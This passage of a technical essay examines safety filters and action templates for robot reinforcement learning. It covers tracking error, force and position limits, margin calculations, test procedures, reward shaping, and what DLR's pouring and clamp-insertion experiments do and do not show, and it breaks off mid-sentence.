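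The second assumption, that the arm follows the request, is never exactly true. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a person use a virtual-reality headset to steer a humanoid robot's arm next to two unpowered wall switches. A filter was set to keep the tool at least 50 millimetres from the switch it was not supposed to touch. The requested pose never came closer than 50.00 millimetres, but the measured pose came as close as 49.04, probably because the arm lagged behind its commands.

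That error is tiny, but fast motion makes it worse. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a real humanoid performing a karate chop under several filters. It concludes that a filter based only on positions and speeds can fail because of inertia and tracking error, while one based only on forces can fail because its model of the robot is imperfect. It recommends using both.

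Limits on the end-effector also don't protect the rest of the arm. Park and colleagues' filter protected only the hand, and they report occasional collisions of the elbow and upper arm. DLR's template likewise limits the hand's pose. A hand pose has only six degrees of freedom, so an arm with seven joints can move its elbow while the hand stays still. A hand pose that is safe with the elbow high may therefore be unsafe with the elbow low.

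Even a filter that treats the hand as a single unit can be too coarse. In a simulation by Liu, Hou and colleagues, a humanoid had to press a button with its index finger. When the filter allowed the whole hand to touch the button and its guard, the middle finger pressed on the guard for over five seconds in each of three runs, with peak forces of 8 to 9.4 newtons. The robot pressed the button every time, so the problem did not show up in the success rate.

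Phase errors matter because each phase has its own limits. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) describes a feedback loop in walking robots. A filter's corrections disturb the motion, the feet touch down unexpectedly, and it becomes unclear which contact model the controller should use, which can disturb the balance further. A template could fail in a similar way. Quere's templates can treat a force of 8 newtons as a sign that an object has reached the table. If an untrained agent bumps a bottle into a shelf with that force, it could trigger the same phase change, and the hand might then release the bottle in mid-air. This is an inference from the transition rule, not a reported accident.

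Finally, a template can perfectly enforce the wrong limit. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports a block-stacking task in which the arm increasingly hit blocks it had already stacked, because the filter did not cover collisions. Spilling is particularly hard to capture as a limit on position. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a person steering a robot spilled sweets by lifting the closed end of an open bag too quickly. That study's filter learned from images that people had labelled as failures, not from a geometric rule.

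Pouring has the same difficulty. Quere's example limit keeps a bottle within about 14 degrees of upright, but sideways acceleration also tilts the liquid's surface, by an angle of

$$\theta = \arctan(a/g)$$

where a is the acceleration and g is gravity. Braking at 2 metres per second squared tilts the surface by 11.5 degrees relative to the table. With the bottle tilted the wrong way by the permitted 14 degrees, the liquid behaves as if the bottle were leaning by about 25. A full bottle could therefore spill without breaking the limit. DLR's ping-pong balls would not have revealed this, so a template for real drinks needs a test with water.

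### Why a position limit does not limit force

DLR's template for inserting a clamp into a table keeps the clamp inside a box 0.8 centimetres wide, 0.8 deep and 10 high. Padalkar and colleagues observed that the arm often pressed too hard inside this box when the reward did not penalise force. The box worked as intended, but it restricts only the clamp's position.

Impedance control acts like a spring between the measured and requested poses, so the force grows with the distance between them. If the clamp rests on the rim of the hole and the requested pose is 1 centimetre lower, a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre produces a force of 10 newtons. At 3 centimetres, the force is 30 newtons, even though both requests can lie inside the same 10-centimetre-high box.

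The force can also build up over several steps, because Quere's template adds each displacement to the last requested pose. If the clamp jams and the agent keeps pushing down, the requested pose moves deeper at every step while the clamp stays where it is. When the clamp comes free, it lurches towards the requested pose. No source reports this happening with a template, but it follows from how the template calculates poses.

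The usual remedy is to keep the request within a fixed distance Δ of the measured pose. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots on real hardware, does this in the low-level controller, which runs 1,000 times a second, and not in the agent's output, which changes ten times a second. The arm can then still move fast through free space, and the limit also holds between the agent's actions. *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Fruit Harvesting* (2025) adopts the same controller. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the resulting bound on the force as

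$$F_{\max} = K\Delta + 2D\Delta f$$

where K is the stiffness, D is the damping and f is the controller's frequency. The second term covers the extreme case in which the gap between the two poses flips from −Δ to Δ within one controller step. With K = 1,000 newtons per metre, Δ = 5 millimetres, D = 40 newton-seconds per metre and f = 1,000 hertz, the first term is 5 newtons and the second is 400. A smoothly moving request would stay far below that total, but the example shows why engineers should measure the force and not rely on the spring term alone.

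A robot with a force sensor can also limit the force directly. In *Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the controller divides each commanded motion into small increments. Once the force along an axis exceeds a limit, the controller discards the part of the next increment that would increase that force. This method still depends on an accurate force reading, and some force may build up before the controller reacts.

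### Calculating the safety margin

The margin is the extra distance a designer leaves between the template's limit and the object it protects. It has to cover errors in calibration, tracking and stopping. If the arm is moving at speed v when it should stop, reacts after a delay τ and brakes at a rate a, then

$$m = \varepsilon_{\text{cal}} + \varepsilon_{\text{track}} + v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The following numbers are illustrative, with a speed of 150 millimetres a second.

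| Source of error | Calculation | Distance (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Object's position | Measured at several points | 3.0 |
| Tool's angle, wrong by 0.5° | 200 mm × sin 0.5° | 1.7 |
| Arm sags under 3 N of unexpected weight | 3 N ÷ 1,000 N/m | 3.0 |
| Reaction delay of 1/30 s | 150 mm/s × 1/30 s | 5.0 |
| Braking at 2,000 mm/s² | 150² ÷ (2 × 2,000) | 5.6 |
| Total | | 18.3 |

A margin of 20 millimetres would be reasonable. The errors should be added in full because they aren't independent. A fast command increases both the delay and the braking distance, and a miscalibrated table is wrong in every episode. Taking the square root of the sum of the squares, as engineers often do for independent errors, would give about 9 millimetres.

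Speed is the easiest thing to change. At 75 millimetres a second, the last two errors shrink to 2.5 and 1.4 millimetres, and the total falls to 11.6 millimetres. The calculation is also somewhat conservative, because an arm that lags behind its requested position has not yet reached the limit when the request stops there. After measuring the real arm's overshoot, the engineer can replace the last two rows with that figure.

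### Checking that the robot can still do the task

An 18-millimetre margin can't fit inside DLR's clamp box, whose sides are only 4 millimetres from its centre. The clamp has to touch the table anyway, so low speed and limited force have to protect the hardware. The box could also keep the robot from reaching the hole.

Suppose the box is centred on the estimated position of the hole and the estimate is wrong by b along one axis. For a box of width w, the clamp fits only if

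$$|b| \le \frac{w}{2} + c$$

where c is the play between the clamp and the hole. With w = 0.8 centimetres and b = 0.5, the centre of the hole lies 0.1 centimetres outside the box. A play of 0.02 centimetres still leaves a gap of 0.08. The template returns every request beyond 0.4 centimetres to 0.4, so if the arm is stiff, no amount of training will let it insert the clamp.

An arm under impedance control might still succeed. If the hole has a sloped edge, the edge can push the clamp sideways, and at a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a force of 1 newton moves the clamp 0.1 centimetres. DLR's arm used impedance control and learned the task, so its position errors must have stayed within what the box and the arm's compliance together allowed. Padalkar and colleagues list four sources of such errors: the arm's kinematics, the grip on the clamp, the impedance controller and the calibration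 of the table. They assume that the hole's orientation is known accurately enough to fix in advance.

If the error comes from the table's calibration, every episode fails, and someone will soon notice. An error in the grip changes each time the robot picks up a clamp, so it is easier to mistake for slow learning. If the grip error varies independently along both horizontal axes with a standard deviation of 0.2 centimetres, the hole's centre lies outside the box in about 9 per cent of episodes. On a stiff arm with little play, success would then level off near 91 per cent however long the agent trained. In the logs, the clamp would be pressed against a wall of the box in most of the failed episodes.

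Before training, an engineer can let the motors yield, seat the clamp in the hole by hand, and check whether the measured pose lies inside the box. Repeating this with several grips shows how much the position varies. If some poses lie outside, the designer has to improve the estimate or widen the box.

### The test sequence

Researchers have published parts of a test procedure. For instance, *Failing Gracefully* (2026) cites a framework that injects faults into robots running ROS, a common robot operating system. The order of the steps below, and any step without a named source, are inferences from how templates work. Each test should start at reduced speed, with foam in place of breakable objects and a person at the emergency stop.

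One test is to replay a known good motion through the template. A person does the task with a joystick, and the software replays the recorded inputs. The active constraints should hardly change a good motion. If they correct it often, either the limits are too tight or an object's position is wrong. For tasks with contact, the replay should stop at first contact, because a good motion can fail after that for reasons unrelated to the template. Padalkar found that a motion learned from hand-guided demonstrations could not join a cable connector, because it did not account for contact forces or errors in the arm's position.

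The tests should drive each input to its extremes. If each of three inputs can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 26 combinations besides standing still. Trying each combination for five seconds in each of the three phases of pouring takes six and a half minutes, plus time to reset. The tests should start close to the limits and with the elbow in different positions.

Liu, Hou and colleagues ran a similar test on their humanoid. In each of 12 rounds, the operator deliberately steered the tool towards the wrong switch. The robot never operated that switch, but the test exposed a software fault. In one round, the tool moved past the edge of the box that represented the switch, and the filter could no longer calculate its limits. The arm froze for 61 seconds until the operator intervened, because the software set no time limit on such a freeze. They also found a standing position from which the arm's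 retreat pose was inside the 50-millimetre limit, so retreating did not help. The fallback therefore needs testing as much as the limit does.

A random agent can send its first million commands to the template's functions on a computer, without a robot. At ten commands a second, an arm would take 28 hours to run them, but a computer can do it much faster. This can reveal constraints that conflict with each other, which Quere's format does not detect.

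Purely random commands don't move the arm far because they mostly cancel out. At 0.15 metres a second and ten commands a second, an agent that always pushes in one direction covers 2.25 metres in 150 steps if nothing stops it. An agent that draws each input evenly between −1 and 1 typically ends up only about 11 centimetres from its starting point along each axis, so it may never reach the mug. The engineer should therefore start the random agent in every phase and also try random commands that each last a second or so.

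A test with no harmful episodes is only limited evidence that a template is safe. If 100 independent episodes pass without harm, the true rate of harmful episodes could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, about two of the 65 episodes that DLR's pouring agent needed to learn on the real arm would be harmful. The agent also changes as it learns, and may find a gap in the limits that random commands missed.

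**Shifting the assumed object position.** The engineer leaves the mug in place and shifts its position in the software by the largest plausible error in each direction, then does the same with its rotation. Liu, Hou and colleagues tried this in their button simulation. With the panel shifted by 30 millimetres and an outdated map, the robot still pressed the button. With the panel rotated by 5 degrees, the robot went through every phase without pressing the button. Neither run caused forbidden contact, but one run per condition isn't enough to show that map errors are generally harmless. The study with the bag of sweets also tested its filter on unfamiliar bags and backgrounds, which is worth copying whenever a camera supplies the positions.

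**The engineer forces phase changes at bad moments**, switching by hand while the arm is moving fast, pointing the wrong way or halfway through a correction. Under the illustrative tilt rule for pouring, an upright thermos 10 centimetres from the mug should be tilted by 0.8 radians (46 degrees). If the Tilt phase began there by mistake, the template would request the whole tilt at once unless it had a speed limit. Liu, Hou and colleagues' simulated filter guards against such changes by making each phase wait for its conditions. For example, it allows a full press only when the fingertip is within 2 millimetres of the button and close to its centre. The test should confirm that the software refuses an early change and that an accepted change doesn't make the requested pose jump.

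### What to record and when to stop

At every step, the log should record the agent's inputs, the requested pose before and after the constraints, the measured pose, the forces, the current phase, its transition distance and the time the step takes. Timing matters because a late command is another source of stopping error. Liu, Hou and colleagues' control loop was supposed to finish within 20 milliseconds but overran in 461 recorded steps.

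Force and position have to be read together. Shan and colleagues point out that a rising force can mean either intended contact or a collision, and use the gap between requested and measured pose to recognise blocked motion. In free space, a growing gap suggests poor tracking. If the force also rises, the arm has probably hit something.

The results should also distinguish a robot that is safe from one that is stuck. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which tests filters that rely on faulty models, counts successes, safety violations and incomplete episodes separately. The study of language-conditioned filters shows why the last category is useful. Some of its robots jittered in front of an obstacle without finishing, and in other runs the filter pushed the gripper into a pose from which it could no longer grasp the block. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control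 in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) doesn't count an insertion as successful if it exceeded the force limit. It also has a separate guard fixed at 75 newtons.

A test should stop at once if an unapproved part touches anything, if the force exceeds its limit, or if the measured pose crosses the template's limit by more than the margin allows for tracking and stopping. In the illustrative table, the tracking and stopping allowances total 13.6 millimetres. The remaining 4.7 millimetres of the margin are for calibration errors, which the logs can't show, so the arm must not move into that part of the margin. A freeze of more than a second should also end the test. On the humanoid, that rule would have stopped the test during the 61-second freeze and another of nearly 9 seconds, but not during the 148 of 158 pauses that lasted at most two control steps.

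After any of these stops, the engineer should find the cause and start the sequence again from the replay. The engineer should also restart from the replay after changing the tool, table or speed limit. For instance, doubling the speed in the margin calculation quadruples the braking distance from 5.6 to 22.5 millimetres, which is more than the whole original margin.

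## Training inside the template

A template limits how the agent can move, but the agent also needs a reward to learn what to do. Padalkar and colleagues take most of that reward from the template, because its transition distances measure how far the robot is from the next phase.

### A reward from the transition distance

After every step, the program compares the transition distance d with its value before the step and rewards the agent for any reduction:

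$$r_t = r_{\text{end}} + k\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) - a_t^{\top} R_a\, a_t - f_t^{\top} R_f\, f_t$$

The agent receives r_end only at the end of an episode, for example for getting both balls into the mug. The constant k weights the reward for progress. The last two terms are penalties. One is the sum of the squares of the agent's inputs, a, weighted by R_a, and the other is the sum of the squares of the contact forces along three axes, f, weighted by R_f.

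For pouring, k is 200 and there is no force cost. For inserting a clamp into a table, k is 300 and each squared newton costs a twelfth of a point. This gives single events the following values in points:

| Event | Pouring | Clamp insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Moving 1 cm closer to the next phase | +2 | +3 |
| Tilting 1° further in the Pour phase | +3.5 | – |
| One input at full strength for one step | −1 | −1 |
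| Contact force of 6 N for one step | – | −3 |
| Contact force of 10 N for one step | – | −8.3 |
| Success | +200 | +50 |
| Collision | −10 | – |

A squared penalty on actions favors gentle ones. Pushing at half strength for two steps covers the same distance as pushing at full strength for one, but incurs half the penalty.

An agent can't collect points by moving back and forth. Within a phase, the progress rewards add up to

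$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} k\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) = k\,(d_0 - d_T)$$

so only the first and last distances count. Discounting complicates this slightly. Ng, Harada and Russell, whose 1999 work on reward shaping Padalkar and colleagues cite, proved that a progress reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form k(d_{t−1} − γd_t), where γ is the discount factor. DLR's formula leaves out γ, which amounts to charging the agent an extra k(1 − γ)d_t at every step. With γ = 0.95 and the thermos 30 centimetres from the mug, the charge is 3 points a step. The agent therefore has an added reason to hurry, which the cost of large inputs partly offsets.

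The sum holds only within one phase, because the distance changes from metres in the Tilt phase to radians in the Pour phase. Suppose the distance is 0.15 metres just before the change, and 0.8 radians of tilt remain just after it. A program that subtracted one from the other would penalize the agent 130 points for starting to pour. To avoid this, the program has to calculate both distances by the same phase's rule. Padalkar and colleagues don't describe how their program handles the change.

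The template's errors also affect the reward. If the software misjudges where the mug is, the agent earns points for approaching the wrong place, and only the reward at the end can correct this behavior.

### Pouring in simulation

The group first trained agents on a simulated KUKA arm, with and without the template, using either a sparse or a shaped reward. The sparse reward came only at the end of an episode, apart from a penalty for large inputs. The shaped reward used the transition distance for agents with the template and the hand-built formula for agents without it.

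Each combination ran for ten sessions of up to 1,400 episodes. An episode failed if the robot hit the mug or table, spilled a ball or ran out of time. All agents used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units and random starting weights.

Padalkar and colleagues repeated the comparison with Truncated Quantile Critics, a relative of Soft Actor-Critic that discards its highest estimates of future reward to avoid over-optimism. The table shows roughly how many episodes the agents needed:

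| Condition | Soft Actor-Critic | Truncated Quantile Critics |
|---|---|---|
| No template, sparse reward | Not within 1,400 | Not within 1,400 |
| No template, shaped reward | 1,200 | 700 |
| Template, sparse reward | 600 | 1,000 |
| Template, shaped reward | 250 | 250 |

The sparse-reward agents give the cleanest comparison because their reward was the same with and without the template. Without the template, no session succeeded under either algorithm.

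Discounting helps explain why the sparse reward was so hard to learn from. Episodes on the real arm later averaged about 150 steps. If the simulated episodes were about as long, a discount factor of 0.95 would reduce the 200 points for success to about 0.1 at the first step, roughly the same as the penalty for a single push at a third of full strength. Until the agent learns to finish faster, it gains almost nothing by attempting the task, while a collision can lose it 10 points at any moment.

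This is probably why many agents without a template hardly moved under Truncated Quantile Critics. They collided more often with the shaped reward than with the sparse one, and Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to the points for progress, which got the robot moving.

They also argue that restricting an agent's actions is more effective than shaping its reward. Their results on learning speed are mixed. With Soft Actor-Critic, the template alone took 600 episodes and the shaped reward alone took 1,200. With Truncated Quantile Critics, the template alone was slower, taking 1,000 episodes to the shaped reward's 700. Combining the two was fastest under both algorithms. Their claim that shaped rewards beat sparse ones by several orders of magnitude is overstated. With the template, shaping made learning 2.4 times faster under one algorithm and 4 times faster under the other.

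The argument for the template is much stronger on safety. Without it, Soft Actor-Critic's median collision rate was 12 per cent with the sparse reward (168 collisions over 1,400 episodes) and 20 per cent with the shaped one. With the template, the learning curves showed no collisions under either algorithm, though Padalkar and colleagues more cautiously report "hardly any collisions or spills" in their discussion. A few spills occurred, mostly early in training, because the agent can still start pouring from a bad position.

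The size of the speed advantage depends on the set-up. In the 2023 version of the study, Padalkar and colleagues reported that agents with a shaped reward and no template needed 600 episodes, the same number as agents with the template and a sparse reward. Some sessions with the template and a sparse reward didn't converge. The study used only Soft Actor-Critic, stopped sessions at 1,250 episodes, and gave agents without a template larger networks, with 150 units per layer instead of 64.

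The rewards differed too. In 2023, agents with the template earned 20 points for success and lost 20 for a collision, and k was 20. The agents with a shaped reward and no template earned 200 points for success and were not penalized for large inputs or for a collision, which only ended the episode. The 2024 version is fairer because it gave all agents the same network and the same rewards for success and collision.

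The template with a shaped reward took 250 episodes in both versions. Its advantage over the hand-built reward grew from 2.4 to 4.8 times because the agents without a template needed more episodes. The template therefore seems to reliably speed up training on this task, but designers can't count on a particular speed-up.

### Pouring on the real arm

The group then moved to SARA, a seven-joint arm built by DLR, and trained only the fastest combination there, the template with a shaped reward and Soft Actor-Critic. Padalkar and colleagues wanted to avoid collisions, and sessions of more than 1,000 episodes would have taken too long on hardware. Their published settings give a good idea of how a session runs:

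1. For the first 1,000 time steps, the program only collects data. By default, the software they used, Stable-Baselines3, sends random inputs during this period.
2. The program then updates the agent eight times after every eight steps, each time with 256 steps drawn from its memory.
3. When an episode ends, a person reports whether both balls are in the mug and prepares the next attempt.

Averaged over five sessions, the agent's success rate reached 100 per cent within 65 episodes, or 9,700 time steps. This took 16 minutes, not counting the resets. If each reset took half a minute, the resets would take twice as long as the training, and a session would last about 50 minutes.

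Padalkar and colleagues report no spills or collisions on the real arm. An episode could fail only through a spill, a collision or the time limit, so the early failures must have been timeouts. The first 1,000 steps, or about seven episodes, tested the template most directly because the agent had not learned anything yet. If the group kept the software's default, the arm executed about 5,000 random commands over the five sessions without hitting anything.

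The real arm needed only about a quarter as many episodes as the simulated one. The study doesn't explain why, but several settings differed. The real arm used a discount factor of 0.98 instead of 0.95. Over 150 steps, this reduces the 200-point reward for success to about 10 points, compared with 0.1 at 0.95. The learning rate was also slightly higher, and the arm was a different model. The real sessions show that an arm can learn to pour this quickly with the template, but not how much of that speed comes from the template.

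The 2023 paper by Padalkar and colleagues gives the same 65 episodes and 16 minutes, although it describes a different reward and a smaller network. Padalkar's 2026 dissertation repeats both numbers. These reports most likely describe one experiment, so together they should count as five sessions, not as independent confirmations.

### Inserting a clamp

Pouring needs no contact between the robot and its surroundings, so the group also tested the method on inserting a grid clamp, a part that DLR uses to rearrange workstations in an experimental factory. Five peg-like heads on the clamp's underside have to enter their holes at the same time and snap in.

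A hand-written program picked up a clamp from one of six places and carried it above the holes, where the agent took over. A person reset the clamps after every sixth episode. The grip and the arm's posture varied between episodes because the pick-up place changed, so the agent had to cope with variation in both.

The template has one phase, in which three inputs move the clamp within its 0.8-centimetre-wide box. The transition distance is the clamp's height above the hole. The agent observes six numbers, three for the clamp's position and three for the contact force. The program registers success when the hand drops below a certain height.

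A reward for losing height doesn't indicate which way to move sideways. In *SHaRe-RL*'s connector task, also on a real arm, an agent with no template and a reward based only on height mostly hovered above the opening and rarely entered it. DLR's box is so narrow that small random movements can find the hole, so a simple reward can be good enough inside a template this tight.

Padalkar and colleagues ran five sessions with the force cost and five without. In both cases, the agent learned the task in just under 70 episodes, or about 17 minutes, although their abstract gives 75. The force cost made little difference to how fast the trained agent finished, but with it the arm pressed much less hard during training. They measured this as the average squared force in each episode, which gives brief peaks extra weight.

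The force penalty was effective because pressing hard can lose more points than the whole insertion earns. Lowering the clamp through the full 10 centimetres of the box earns 30 points and success earns another 50, while pressing with 10 newtons for one second loses 83. A much higher penalty weight could have taught the agent to avoid contact altogether, so the weight has to suit the forces that the task requires.

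Without the force cost, the agents reached 100 per cent success after 70 episodes and then began to fail again. The forces rose after about 80 to 90 episodes. Padalkar and colleagues explain that the agent keeps exploring and often presses too hard, which makes failure more likely. Soft Actor-Critic encourages this exploration by giving the agent a bonus for varying its actions. If gentle and rough insertions earn nearly the same reward, little keeps the agent from drifting towards rough ones.

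A designer can avoid such late failures by keeping the force penalty, or by stopping training and saving the agent once it succeeds reliably. The group's 2025 follow-up method instead uses demonstrations to decide where the agent should explore less.

But the force cost is only a penalty, so the template enforces limits on the clamp's position while the agent has to learn to limit the clamp's force. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* makes the same division in simulation. Its controller keeps the gain, which determines how strongly the arm corrects position errors, within a permitted range, while its agent learns to respect a force limit through the reward. The gain always stayed in its range, but the trained agents completed the insertion without exceeding the force limit in only 85.8 per cent of attempts, compared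 with 50.1 per cent for a controller with a fixed gain.

The controller in *SHaRe-RL* limits the force directly. It allows commands of up to 7 newtons in free space and reduces that limit towards 2 newtons as measured contact force grows. People steering the arm with this adaptive limit succeeded in all 50 trials and took 6.5 seconds on average. With the limit held constant at the lower contact level, success fell to 78 per cent and the average time rose to 8.7 seconds. An enforced force limit therefore doesn't have to make the robot slow or weak, and DLR's clamp template would be safer with one.

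### How much zero collisions proves

Five pouring sessions of 65 episodes make about 325 episodes on the real arm, plus any that the group ran after the agent had learned the task. If every episode has the same probability p of a collision and the episodes are independent, the probability of seeing none is

$$(1 - p)^{325}$$

This falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.0092, so with 95 per cent confidence the true collision rate is below about 0.9 per cent. That is far lower than the rates of 12 and 20 per cent for the simulated agents without a template. But a rate of 0.9 per cent could still cause a lot of damage, because about 45 per cent of 65-episode sessions would include at least one collision.

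The episodes in a session aren't independent, because each one starts with what the agent learned in earlier ones. A more cautious calculation treats each session as one observation. With no collisions in five sessions, the upper limit on the share of sessions with a collision is 45 per cent. This is the same figure as before, but this calculation assumes only that the sessions are independent.

Even that is doubtful, since all five sessions used the same template and a mug in the same known position. If the most likely cause of a collision is a wrong position or a badly calibrated arm, repeating the task 325 times in one place is closer to one test than to 325. The result is good evidence that random and half-trained agents couldn't find a way to cause a collision with this template on this table, but weak evidence about a robot that has to locate the mug with a camera.

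The group also did not run the real arm without the template, so there is no direct comparison. It was reasonable not to risk this, but a short run might have been enough. At the simulated collision rate of 12 per cent, an agent without a template would have about eight collisions in 65 episodes. A slow arm, a foam mug and a padded table could have made those collisions harmless.

The ten clamp sessions total about 700 episodes, again without an observed collision. But this task involves contact, and jamming the clamp against the table with excessive force doesn't necessarily count as a collision. The force measurements are better evidence, and they show that the template alone did not keep contact gentle.

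### Fewer inputs or enforced limits

The pouring template reduces the agent's inputs from six to three, changes what those inputs do in each phase, and enforces limits on the result. Padalkar and colleagues switched these features on or off together, so their study can't show which one made learning faster and which made it safer. The reward also changed in the comparison of shaped rewards.

A better experiment would train four groups of agents with the same reward: six inputs without limits, six inputs with limits, three inputs without limits and three inputs with limits. In the Tilt phase, a constraint does the tilting, and an agent without it could never start to pour. The experiment would therefore have to keep that constraint in both groups with three inputs and remove only the protective limits, such as those that keep the thermos above the table.

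The limits probably provide most of the protection, since an agent with three unrestricted inputs can still drive a thermos into the table. The inputs may well account for more of the speed, because a push towards the mug makes progress in every phase. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction with these templates.

*SHaRe-RL* comes closest, though it uses a different kind of task structure. A fixed program made the approach and pressed downwards, while the agent controlled only two horizontal directions and one rotation. Agents trained without this structure also had to control the height. After three hours of training on a real arm without demonstrations, agents with the structure inserted the connector in 35 per cent of attempts, compared with 5 per cent for agents without it and 2 per cent for random actions. The figures for trained agents are averages over three training runs, with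 20 attempts per run.

This supports the idea that structure helps, but the reward also differed: agents with the structure were rewarded only for success, while the others were rewarded at every step based on height. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of having fewer inputs from the effects of the hand-written approach and the constant downward push. The structure wasn't sufficient by itself, since raising success to 95 per cent took demonstrations and live corrections by a person.

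Researchers could learn more about DLR's template without training new agents. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* records the agent's request, the command after enforcement and the physical response as separate signals, to distinguish what the agent learned from what the controller imposed. The same records from a pouring session would show how often the protective limits changed a command. If they did so mainly in the first few episodes, the agent had learned to stay within them. If they were still changing commands after 65 episodes, the trained agent would depend on them and shouldn't run without them.

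## What a tight template costs, and when to widen it

An agent can learn everything its template allows and still do the task worse than the robot could. If the template caps the thermos's speed at 0.15 metres a second and the mug is 60 centimetres away, the trip takes at least four seconds, no matter how many episodes the agent trains for. This limit on what training can achieve is the template's performance ceiling.

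### The performance ceiling

Let J(π) again be the average total reward of a policy, Π the set of all policies the robot could follow, and Π_T the smaller set that the template can produce. Then

$$J^*_T = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_T} J(\pi) \ \le\ \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi) = J^*$$

because the best member of a part can't beat the best member of the whole. If training ends with the policy π̂, its total shortfall is

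$$J^* - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{(J^* - J^*_T)}_{\text{cost of the template}} + \underbrace{(J^*_T - J(\hat\pi))}_{\text{left to learn}}$$

Removing the template removes its limit on performance, but may leave the agent with far more to learn. In an extreme case, none of DLR's simulated agents with a sparse reward and no template learned to pour within 1,400 episodes. A tight template usually helps the agent learn faster but lowers the best performance it can reach. More training doesn't raise that limit, so a template that helps a robot in its first hour may hold it back after a hundred hours.

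A tight template can reduce performance only modestly. In Perkins and Barto's pendulum experiment, the agent with the safest list of controllers took about 12 per cent longer to reach its goal than the fastest agent. The loss depends on what the template excludes. No good pouring policy drives the thermos through the table, so forbidding that doesn't reduce performance, but a rule against sideways movement while pouring may do so, because some of those movements are harmless and a few are useful.

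### When a limit costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* turns this distinction into a theorem. It compares a filtered agent with the best policy that never fails, and proves that the filter need not lower the result in the long run. The condition is a perfect filter, which has to meet two requirements:

1. Whatever the agent proposes, the executed action keeps the robot inside the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure forever.
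2. If the proposed action already does that, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The reasoning is short. Any policy that runs through a perfect filter is safe, so it can't earn more than the best safe policy. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, which the filter doesn't touch, so it earns as much with the filter as without. The best achievable values are therefore equal from every safe starting state s:

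$$V^*_{\text{filtered}}(s) = V^*_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

If a filter also blocks some safe actions, it may change the policy the agent was supposed to find, and the equality can fail. The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in a safe state, that rewards are bounded, and that the robot's behaviour and the filter stay the same throughout. It doesn't cover how long training takes.

The second requirement is hard to meet. In the shelf example, projection meets it because it allows every safe step, but the barrier rule doesn't because it never lets the tool reach the limit. If the task is to slide a plate right up to the limit, only the barrier rule reduces performance.

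DLR's pouring template is much further from perfect, because it excludes many safe motions to keep the number of inputs to three. The theorem doesn't justify those exclusions. But the convergence argument requires only a fixed template, bounded rewards and an agent that observes everything the template's behaviour depends on, including the phase. Under these conditions, an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges inside the template, to the best result the template permits.

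The comparison with "the best safe policy" can also hide unnecessary caution. A policy counts as safe here only if failure has zero probability under the engineer's model, including every disturbance the model allows. If the engineer assumes position errors of 2 centimetres that never occur, the best safe policy must allow for them too. The filter loses no performance by that standard, although the robot may stay farther from the shelf than it needs to.

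The experiments accompanying the theorem used a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling fast inside a square wall. Computing a perfect filter becomes impractical beyond about six state dimensions, and the car had more than 40 observations, so the experiments used two approximate filters. One used a neural network to judge whether a state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback manoeuvre, and accepted the action only if the car reached a known safe state in time.

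Over five training runs per task, the simulating filter had no violations. The network-based filter had some, but fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. Agents trained with either filter ended up performing at least as well as the unfiltered ones. On the circling task, agents trained with the simulating filter also learned faster and finished with better results, probably because without it the car drives fast near a wall and many episodes end in crashes.

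These results weaken the common belief that strict safety has to reduce performance. But they are easier to achieve with a car than with many other robots, because a stopped car is safe. A walking robot in mid-stride has no equally simple safe state, and a robot arm that brakes hard may spill a drink it is carrying. The simulating filter also needs predictions that match the real machine.

### Averaging with a base controller

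A designer can also restrict an agent by averaging its output with that of a base controller. Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula

$$u = \frac{u_{\text{agent}} + w\,u_{\text{base}}}{1 + w}$$

With a weight w of 4, the agent contributes a fifth of the command and the base controller four fifths. Cheng and colleagues wanted to reduce the large differences between training runs that start from different random seeds. Suppose the agents from many runs choose actions with a standard deviation of 0.5 in one state. Averaging their actions with the base controller's at w = 4 reduces the standard deviation to 0.1. The variance, which is its square, falls from 0.25 to 0.01, a factor of 25.

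Their first theorem gives the general result that the policy variance caused by learning updates falls by a factor of (1 + w)². It applies to algorithms that follow an estimated gradient of the reward, with a small learning rate and a continuous set of actions in which the average of any two permitted actions is also permitted. The theorem covers variation in what the agent learns, not the noise it adds to explore, but the formula scales that noise down by the same factor, so the arm also moves less erratically.

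The price is a pull towards the base controller, which Cheng and colleagues call bias. Let D be the distance between the base controller and the best policy, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. They state that, after training has converged, the combined policy's distance from the best one is at most

$$\frac{w}{1+w}\,D$$

This gives 0.8 D for w = 4. The formula shows the right tendency, but its exact value should be treated with caution because it fits a robot that follows the base controller at random 80 per cent of the time better than one that averages two commands. If the best action is always 1 and the base controller always outputs 0, an agent that outputs 1 produces a weighted average of 0.2. This never matches the best action, so the distance on their scale is 1, not 0.8.

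The range of possible commands is more informative for a designer. If the agent's output lies between −1 and 1 and the base controller outputs 0.5, then with w = 4 the robot can execute anything from 0.2 to 0.6. Averaging with a limited agent is therefore a template that permits only a narrow band of actions around a scaled-down base command. The agent can learn to output 1 when the task requires a command of 0.6, but if the task requires 0.9, the designer would have to reduce w to 0.25, because training alone can't extend the range.

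Cheng and colleagues' second theorem concerns stability. It guarantees that the robot's state s, measured from its target, ends up and stays within

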